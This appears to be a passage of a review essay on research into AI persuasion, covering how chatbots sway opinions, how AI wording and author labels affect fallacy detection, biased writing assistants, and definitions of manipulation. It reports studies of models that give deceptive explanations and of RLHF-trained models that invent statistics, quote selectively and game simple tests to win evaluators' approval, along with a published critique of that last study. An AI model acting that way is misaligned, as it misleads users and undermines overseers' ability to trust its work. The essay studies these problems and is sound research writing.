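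This is hard to reconcile with the British experiments, in which the prompt helped GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The American experiments covered only two issues, so the prompt may work better on some subjects than others. Newer GPT models may also do something persuasive by default that the prompt discourages.

Chen, Kalla and Le had one AI model read samples of the conversations and propose explanations for the differences, then reduced these to ten strategies. Another model rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on how strongly they used each strategy. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for its calls to action, such as urging people to contact a representative or sign a petition. Across all the conversations, each one-step increase in the rating for calls to action was associated with 0.38 points more movement on a five-point opinion scale. For sources, evidence and numbers, the figure was 0.007,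 effectively zero. Each one-step increase in how strongly the chatbot challenged or rebutted the person was associated with 0.33 points less movement.

These patterns may arise because listeners' attitudes affect which strategies the chatbot uses. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems to agree, and to rebut someone who keeps objecting. Sceptical people may also ask for more evidence, so conversations full of sources could include many listeners who were hard to persuade from the start, which would hide any benefit of the evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le say that only an experiment that randomly assigned the strategies could settle the matter. The British experiments did this, which is a reason to give their results more weight, at least for the models they tested.

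### Learning or giving in

If more claims do make a chatbot more persuasive, it may be because people learn from them, since each relevant fact is a reason to reconsider. Or people may give in, as the stadium voter did, because the claims come faster than they can check or answer them. With the facts prompt, the newer GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, or one every 20 seconds in a conversation of average length (nine minutes), including the time the person spent typing. If people give in because they can't keep up, chatbots are exploiting the gap between intuition and articulation.

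In the third experiment, the debate prompt and the prompt to show that other people agree produced almost the same number of claims, 12.8 and 12.0, but the debate prompt was about two points more persuasive. If sheer volume wore people down, the two prompts should have worked about equally well, because a listener has as much trouble checking a poll result as checking a jobs figure. The content of the claims evidently mattered. This fits better with the idea that people learned from the claims, because evidence that a policy works is a stronger reason to support it than its popularity.

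Research on conspiracy theories also supports the view that people learn from chatbots rather than being overwhelmed by them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations with an AI were just as effective when the researchers described it as an expert, implying it was human. The paper attributes the effect to the facts and evidence, and suggests that a human expert who could present the same material as calmly would do equally well. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was biased, so listeners also consider who is speaking. They would find that harder if they were simply overwhelmed.

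About 40% of GPT-4o's effect also remained after a month. People who gave in only because they had no reply might be expected to return to their old view once they had time to think. The other 60% may have faded because people had given in this way, or because they forgot facts they had learned.

The accuracy findings do little to show whether listeners are giving in without thinking or learning from what they are told. False claims could persuade as well as true ones in either case, because someone who carefully considers a false claim and has no reason to doubt it will learn something false. Learning therefore does not guarantee that people end up better informed, and even true facts can mislead if the speaker leaves out the ones that matter.

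A better test would vary how much opportunity people have to check the claims. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a stadium by 6 points when it makes five claims and by 12 when it makes 25. Researchers could tell half the participants to spend an hour looking up the claims, then ask everyone again a day later. If the claims were accurate and people had learned from them, most of the extra 6 points should remain among those who checked. If people had given in because they couldn't keep up, those who checked should lose much more of that extra support than those who only waited.

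A second test could vary the relevance of the claims. The chatbot could still make 25 claims, but 20 of them would be true and irrelevant, such as the height of the roof and the number of seats. If people were learning from the claims, their views should move about as far as they did with five claims, but if they were overwhelmed, their views should move almost as far as they did with 25. Afterwards, the researchers could ask people to explain in their own words why they changed their minds, to see whether they understood the reasons or only remembered that there were many.

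None of the three persuasion studies ran either test. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to vary the truth of the claims, and Lin and colleagues removed the facts, but neither gave people a better chance to check what they heard. On current evidence, learning probably explains more of the average effect than giving in does. Giving in may still explain part of the effect in the conversations most packed with claims, where even a well-informed listener would struggle to answer them all.

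## How AI wording affects people's ability to spot bad arguments

A listener who cannot check 25 claims during a conversation can still ask whether those claims support the conclusion. The stadium voter did not need the city's budget to notice that 1,100 jobs at the ballpark may not add 1,100 jobs to the city. Researchers have tested how well people notice such flaws when an AI writes the argument, rewrites it or only seems to have written it. People usually sense that a simple bad argument is bad, but emotional wording makes it somewhat harder for them to say why. In one experiment, readers were far more forgiving when they thought a human had written the argument.

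### One fallacy in plain and emotional wording

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments from teaching materials. They had four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite the arguments to stir up an emotion without changing the reasoning. The table shows the kind of change they asked for.

| Wording | Argument |
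|---|---|
| Plain | Being overweight leads to a shortened lifespan because it's unhealthy. |
| Emotional | Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan because it's tragically unhealthy. |

Both versions are circular, because "unhealthy" here means little more than "likely to shorten life". The three extra adverbs add emotion but don't support the conclusion. Other rewrites added a whole sentence. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, and the emotional version added an invitation to picture ferrets darting playfully around the room.

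Three people judged each of the 200 originals and 800 rewrites, choosing one of five fallacies or "none". They called about 91% of the originals fallacious and about 86% of the rewrites, a relative drop of 5.5%. Every argument in the experiment was fallacious, so a reader who called everything fallacious would have scored 100%. The drop could therefore mean that readers got worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or only that they became slightly more lenient.

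Readers were worse at naming the fallacy in the rewrites than in the originals. Chen and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when readers miss fallacies or raise false alarms. Suppose 40 arguments are circular, and readers label 30 arguments circular, 24 of them correctly. They have found 24/40 = 0.6 of the circular arguments, and 24/30 = 0.8 of their labels are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two figures, 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.69. Readers' average F1 across the types of fallacy was 0.563 on the originals and about 0.48 on the rewrites, a relative drop of 14.5%.

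Part of this drop may have occurred because some rewrites changed the fallacy. Annotators who checked a sample of 200 rewrites found that 89% kept the original reasoning. If a rewrite turns a circular argument into a hasty generalisation, a reader who correctly labels the new fallacy is marked wrong. The sample included rewrites by weaker models and a rewriting method that Chen and colleagues later dropped, so the rewrites in the main experiment were probably more faithful. But even if only 5% of them changed the fallacy, that could account for about a third of the drop.

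The rewrites were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, and readers rated the arguments an average of 1.67 out of 5, on a scale starting at 1. When the models only added or substituted emotionally loaded words, F1 fell by 16% as readers had more difficulty saying what was wrong, yet they found the arguments slightly less convincing than the plain ones. Emotional wording seems to have widened the gap between intuition and articulation by making flaws harder to name while leaving people's judgement of the arguments much the same.

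Readers also reported the emotion they felt most strongly. Their F1 was 0.53 when they felt enjoyment, 0.44 when they felt nothing in particular, 0.34 when sad and 0.28 when afraid. Fear may impair people's reasoning. Readers may also have felt afraid because they had already missed the flaw, since a threat is more frightening when the argument for it seems sound.

### When readers think a human wrote it

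In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) kept the wording the same and changed only what they told readers about the author. They asked 505 Americans to read 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that fear of snakes has long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to tradition. The researchers told each of four groups that the comments had a different source: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about the author.

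Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Nahar and colleagues define the "fallacy penalty" as the average rating of the sound comments minus that of the fallacious ones. A penalty of zero would mean that readers rated fallacious comments as highly as sound ones. With no label, the penalty was 3.87 − 2.40 = 1.47 points.

| Author label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Fallacy penalty |
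|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The label made almost no difference to the ratings of sound comments. But readers who believed that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, rated the fallacious ones almost a point higher than readers who had no label. They also trusted the commenter more and spent about six seconds less on each comment. They were just as confident in their ratings as readers who saw an AI label.

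People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance, so one of the two labels that made readers most forgiving was accurate. Participants tended to take this label to mean that the ideas were human and the AI had only polished them, and they seem to have judged the reasoning more favorably because they thought it came from a person.

Readers were no more critical with the AI label than with no label. Trust in the commenter was lowest in the group with no label, at 2.83 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for the AI label and 3.69 for the human label. Perhaps people who read anonymous comments in 2026 already suspect that a machine wrote them. If so, a human label may reassure them more than an AI label alarms them.

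With about 100 people in each group, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it held among participants who correctly remembered their label. But the effect is very large for a single line of text, and earlier studies of author labels found mixed results, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

A much smaller experiment with spoken debates suggests the same thing. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers turned the transcripts into audio with two similar male voices and played them to 15 listeners in three groups of five.

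Listeners who did not know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time. The rate was 34% among those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and 35% among those who knew which speakers were AI. Knowing that an AI was present seems to have had about the same effect as knowing which speakers were AI. In their comments, both informed groups were also more critical of the AI's arguments.

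However, each group had five people, so one listener who always changed position, rather than never, would raise the group's rate by 20 percentage points. The gap between the groups was 27 or 28 points, so one or two unusually open-minded listeners could have produced most of it. The figures also count any change of position, not only changes towards the AI's side.

### Models that argue well and judge badly

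The people who debated the models directly were harder to persuade. They picked topics they had strong opinions about, from cats and dogs to the legalisation of cannabis. Of those who debated GPT-4 Turbo with a set of formal debating rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, though the group still rated its persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5.

De Wynter and Yuan also tested whether models understand the arguments they make. They had four other models, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, judge the transcripts. The models had to find each argument, mark whether it had relevant reasons, score its strength and choose a winner. Five professional annotators did the same task without knowing that some of the debaters were machines.

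The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which equals 1 when two judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on the quality of the arguments. The models' agreement with them ranged from about zero to 0.6, and no model averaged more than 0.3. The models were also less consistent, choosing the debater they had given the most points as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

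De Wynter and Yuan conclude that an agent can argue successfully without understanding what it is talking about, much as Socrates said of orators. They kept the finding that the models could not show such understanding in the version they published in July 2026. But the models that judged the debates were not the ones that had debated, so the experiment does not show that any single model could argue well and judge badly. Some of the judging was also hard for people, and the annotators' agreement on who had won was only 0.41.

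All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to three later models, and all three could tell fallacious comments from sound ones, whatever the label. The penalty for fallacious comments ranged across labels from 1.17 to 1.34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.65 to 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nahar and colleagues emphasise that labels swayed the models much less than they swayed people. But people who saw no label separated good arguments from bad more sharply by this measure than any of the three models, with a penalty of 1.47 points. Companies have since released more capable models, which may do better.

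### Explanations for false claims

In the comments and debates, people had to judge the reasoning. More often, people who ask an AI a question want to know whether a claim is true, and the reasoning comes with the answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT trial of honest and deceptive explanations, in which 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then revise their ratings. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

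A wrong AI verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. In both cases, the verdict accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. People seem to have deferred to the AI's answer more than they were persuaded by its argument.

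Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the truth. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The result therefore does not show that deceptive explanations are better arguments than honest ones.

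Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning they would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. One of GPT-3's explanations for a false headline about an abortion-rights event described a bus tour instead. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Nobody had asked them to check the logic, so some must have noticed the flaw on their own or at least felt that something was missing.

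People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading such an explanation. Overconfidence could explain this, but Danry and colleagues did not measure what people knew.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covered trivia and contains a mistake. Its example of a true statement is that the black box in a plane is black, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation marked as deceptive was right. The main results concern headlines, which the researchers checked with guidance from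 a professional fact-checker.

### Training on human approval

Danry and colleagues told GPT-3 to justify wrong answers, but a model could also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Many companies post-train their chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score well. If raters sometimes approve of a wrong answer because it sounds right, this training rewards the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

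Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models released in 2023. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five recruits checked the answers, and 10 programming students checked the code. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

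| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings collected for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first case, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

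After training, the reading model made up more believable evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and stopped contradicting itself. In one answer about academic publishing, it invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to try. The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train this model on, so they used a stand-in for human approval.

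Time pressure probably helped the reading model. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. They could only skim it and had to rely partly on the model's account.

A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for a model to score well without doing the task. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but the increases of 24 and 18 percentage points are poor evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice.

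### How far the results apply to politics

Most of these experiments asked people to judge an argument or an answer, and Nahar and colleagues first gave participants a short introduction to fallacies. A voter chatting about a stadium gets no such prompting, so she will probably miss more flaws than the participants did, although the headline trial suggests she would still notice some.

The flaws were also easier to find than many in politics. A reader who knows nothing about ferrets can still see that being popular does not make them good pets. Nahar and colleagues chose to study fallacies because readers can judge them without outside knowledge. But the voter can catch the flaw in the promise of stadium jobs only if she knows or works out something that is not in the argument. The same is true when a speaker tells her only the facts that favour one side. An experiment on obvious fallacies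 therefore gives little evidence of how often people catch these subtler flaws.

People examine arguments against their own political side more closely. A Democrat might catch a fallacy in a pro-Republican comment, whether a human or an AI wrote it, and overlook the same fallacy in a pro-Democratic one. Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out divisive topics. A party label could easily matter more than a human or AI label, but none of these experiments compared the two.

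A reader of a two-sentence comment also cannot ask a question. In a conversation, the voter could ask why the jobs would be new, and the weakness of the argument might become clear. But a fluent chatbot might just as easily reply with another weak argument. Of these experiments, only De Wynter and Yuan's let people answer back, and few of the debaters changed their minds. But the debaters had chosen topics they cared about, and few voters care that much about how a city pays for its stadium.

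The finding about human authors may matter most for politics, because a campaign can easily pass off AI text as a person's own words. Posing as a human may mainly help a persuader whose argument is bad, since Nahar and colleagues found that labels made no difference to how people judged sound arguments. That would explain why, in the research on conspiracy theories, an AI presenting sound evidence was no more persuasive when the researchers implied that it was a human expert.

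## What happens when AI supplies the words for someone's opinion

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or polish their writing, including posts and letters about politics. If they present AI text as their own words, a campaign does not need to do it for them. In three experiments, a writing assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. Most participants thought its suggestions were balanced.

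### The first biased autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to answer a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete based on GPT-3. About 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing, it suggested how to continue, and they could press tab to accept its words. In one group, hidden instructions made the autocomplete argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

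Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Opinions changed less than the writing did, with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant saying in a survey after the task that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

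Paid participants might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains part of the effect on their writing. The assistant shifted the fastest writers' posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it still shifted the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and about a quarter accepted no suggestions.

Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those it agreed with said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. Jakesch and colleagues identified these groups by asking people after the task what they had thought beforehand. Even those answers leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, so some people may have misremembered their earlier opinion.

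In early trials, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers kept it biased by inserting a hidden reminder just before each writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete has no such reminder and would probably steer writers less strongly, although people use autocomplete every day, not just for six minutes as in the study.

### Five more topics and two kinds of warning

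*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some had an autocomplete that used GPT-3.5 to suggest phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

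People who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the position its suggestions supported than the control group did, on a five-point scale. That is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the effect of a persuasive conversation with a chatbot in the British experiments, though the topics and participants differed. The autocomplete also changed opinions more than the list did. If it had worked only by informing people, the list should have worked about as well. But people read the list once, before writing, while the suggestions kept appearing just when they were looking for something to say, so the comparison can't separate the effect of writing from that of timing.

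Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Williams-Ceci's own comment is more cautious and could mean only that the average shift was calculated with these participants included. Those who accepted no suggestions also chose to ignore them, so they may already have differed from the other participants. It is too early to conclude that ignoring autocomplete suggestions offers no protection.

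The second experiment is stronger evidence that opinions changed, because the researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their views weeks earlier. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 wrote the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People's opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not.

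About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. Telling participants about the bias, either before or straight after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, though Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected it to. The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the task, so nobody knows whether the shift would last or grow with daily use.

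### Why the words change the writer

Williams-Ceci suggests three possible explanations. Under self-perception theory, people infer their opinions partly from their actions, so someone who has written in favour of testing concludes that she must favour it. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of believing one thing and having written another, which people can relieve by adjusting the belief. In biased scanning, writing about one side brings its arguments to mind, and they are still in mind when the writer answers the survey.

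A vague opinion may also change to fit the first wording offered. The writer leans one way but hasn't yet found the words for it, and the assistant supplies them first. This would be a direct case of a persuader using the gap between intuition and articulation.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with the biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked what they had been thinking. Once a suggestion appeared, many had stopped looking for their own ideas and only considered whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. People then added their own experiences and rephrased the suggestions, but usually kept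 the underlying idea.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Each suggestion about a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished post, about two of which the writer had typed. Part of this association must arise because autocomplete continues the text already on the page, so people who write about loneliness get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

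The evidence best fits the idea that the assistant chooses the topics and people then persuade themselves. New information cannot fully explain the effect, since the list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions. Copying cannot fully explain it either, since the suggestions also influenced what people typed themselves. People in the choice-blindness experiments also moved further towards a planted answer when they argued for it. But none of the autocomplete experiments was designed to separate self-perception, dissonance and biased scanning.

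No one has shown that vague opinions are the easiest to shape. If they are, people who had no firm view weeks earlier should change their views the most. The interviews weakly support this, because two people who disagreed with the assistant wrote rebuttals instead of going along with it, although the assistant had still chosen what they argued about.

This account would explain why warnings failed. A warned writer will look out for suggestions she disagrees with, but she was probably doing that already. The suggestions that influence her are the ones she finds acceptable, and a warning does not help her work out what she would have written without them.

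### What ordinary assistants do to an opinion

Commercial assistants don't usually have instructions to take sides, but they still change how an opinion comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's 0 to 100 rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time.

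About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and readers found the text 23.4 points more informative. All three models had similar effects. The effects were smaller but still present when the model was given the writer's full paragraph. Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views look more extreme. Yet in a follow-up, telling writers that it tends to do so did not change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it.

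In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, the AI versions changed opinions by 1.4 points more than the human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most and undetectable where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the AI versions persuade more because of the distortion. But AI also changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so some of the advantage may come from replacing poor writing with competent writing.

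An assistant can even reverse a writer's meaning while correcting grammar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A version of Claude told to fix only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The edited sentence was fluent, but its reason no longer supported its conclusion.

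Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on AI were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. AI made the British writers sound more extreme, but they had already told the model what they thought. An assistant may exaggerate an opinion it is given and stay neutral when it is given none. The heavy users also chose to rely on AI, and people with no strong opinion may be more willing to let it write their essay.

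### From one post to a whole network

A small change matters more if an assistant makes it for everybody. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to turn human-written arguments into social media posts and to improve existing posts. They told the models to preserve the original meaning. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its similarity to texts that people had already labelled.

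Models from different companies tilted posts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. When Google's Gemma 3 improved existing posts, it shifted them in favour of every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the tilt may reflect generally positive wording rather than a political leaning. The software that scored the posts may also have counted a more enthusiastic style as a stronger opinion.

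To estimate what such edits could do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the posts they read:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of posts read

Here λ is stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The AI rewrites each post before anyone reads it, which pulls it towards a fixed point ν:

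edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose everyone in a town starts with support for the stadium at 40 out of 100, and the assistant moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80 (m = 0.9, ν = 80). Residents give their original opinion a weight of 20% (λ = 0.2).

| Round | Residents' opinion | Opinion in their edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
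| 2 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 47.2 | 50.4 |
| Long run | 51.4 | 54.3 |

The assistant never changes a post by more than 4 points, but the town's opinion shifts by 11.4 points and ends up narrowly in favour, because each round of edits starts from opinions that earlier edits have already shifted. In this simple case, the final shift is the first edit multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), which is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9.

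The result depends heavily on how much weight residents give their original opinion. If that weight were 50%, the town would move by only 3.6 points, less than the shift from the first edit. The example also assumes that everyone uses the assistant for every post and that readers take the posts at face value. But it leaves out how reading their own edited posts might affect the writers.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated how opinions would shift on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users if 60% of them let Gemma edit their posts. The average opinion on abortion moved up to 8.9 times as far as the average edit shifted a post, and it moved most when people were least stubborn. Nobody has measured such an effect on a real platform. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years but has since withdrawn it.

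A platform can also bias an AI's comments through the instructions it gives the AI. X has a feature that uses xAI's Grok to explain other people's posts. The researchers ran its published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's comments supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. When the researchers removed a guideline to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, but the test shows that a single instruction users may never see can affect what they read about each other's opinions.

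### When AI helps people say what they mean

The writers in the British study preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so they were not just saving effort. AI also narrowed the gap in how confident writers seemed, adding 18 points for those whose own paragraphs seemed least confident and 3 points for those who already seemed confident. A resident who writes badly might therefore get a fairer hearing from the city council.

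But when a writer says "that's what I meant", she may have already held the opinion, or the wording may have just given it to her. The voter in the stadium example approved the letter asking for a fair share of the returns, although she doubted there would be any. Asking people for their opinions beforehand, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in their second experiment, helps show which happened.

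An AI assistant can also improve a conversation without changing people's positions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat. Some had an assistant that suggested ways to make their messages more understanding before they sent them. The suggestions improved the reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, while their opinions on gun policy stayed about the same. This is a good result if the aim is mutual understanding, though politer wording could also hide how strongly someone objects.

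*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, describes a system that reads each group member's opinion, drafts a statement for the whole group and revises it after members criticise the draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views tended to move closer together afterwards. The successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

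However, the system did not check facts, and a group can agree on something false. The voter and her neighbour might both accept a statement that the city should invest in the stadium if residents share the returns, which would again leave out her main objection. A mediator with a consistent bias would also affect every group that used it. People using this system can at least criticise a draft before they accept it, whereas autocomplete offers a sentence before they have worked out what they think.

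Developers could make writing assistants more faithful to users' positions, but users may like them less. Röttger and colleagues found that instructing a model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. They then had the model write several drafts and used a separate system to pick the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Writers also wanted to seem clear and confident, and the chosen drafts made them seem less so than the usual AI text did.

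Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea is his. This should stop an assistant from choosing his topic, but it may still change how he expresses his opinion. The British writers had also written their own paragraphs first, and most of the time they still preferred the AI's version.

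## Telling manipulation from persuasion, and measuring it

A writing assistant can change a resident's mind about a stadium without telling her anything false, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it manipulated her. Researchers measuring manipulation have to choose a definition and decide whether to count a model's attempts to manipulate people or its success in changing their minds.

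### Hard cases for the main definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups. The first treats it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often because she does not notice the influence or its purpose. The second treats it as trickery that leaves her with a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention on something unimportant. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of force, such as nagging. The table applies these ideas to four cases.

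| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mayor tells a voter two true facts and leaves out a third that would reverse her conclusion | Partly | Yes | No |
| A health campaign shows frightening but accurate pictures of what smoking does | No | No | No |
| A team's owners secretly run a chatbot that gives residents sound arguments for a stadium | Yes | Partly | No |
| A teenager nags a parent for a new phone | No | No | Yes |

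The mayor does not bypass the voter's reasoning in any simple sense, since he needs her to put the two facts together. Trickery describes what he does better, because he knowingly leaves her with a misleading picture of the deal. Philosophers disagree about what follows if he sincerely thinks the missing fact is trivial. Some say manipulation depends on whether the speaker thinks he is giving a bad reason, and by that test the mayor is not manipulating her. Others say it depends on whether the reason really is bad, in which case he could manipulate her without knowing it.

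The speaker's own standard is even harder to apply to a chatbot, because people disagree about whether a model has beliefs or intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their definition on a system's outputs, regardless of its intentions. But their definition leaves open whether omitting a true fact counts as misrepresentation.

The smoking campaign is a problem for the view that all appeals to emotion are manipulative. Fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer, and a smoker who feels none may have misjudged the danger. Under the trickery definition, whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion fits the facts. If a chatbot warns that a stadium could force the city to close its libraries, an observer can't tell whether the warning is manipulative without knowing something about the city's budget.

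Framing raises a similar difficulty. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other, so some people see nothing manipulative in choosing the wording deliberately. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

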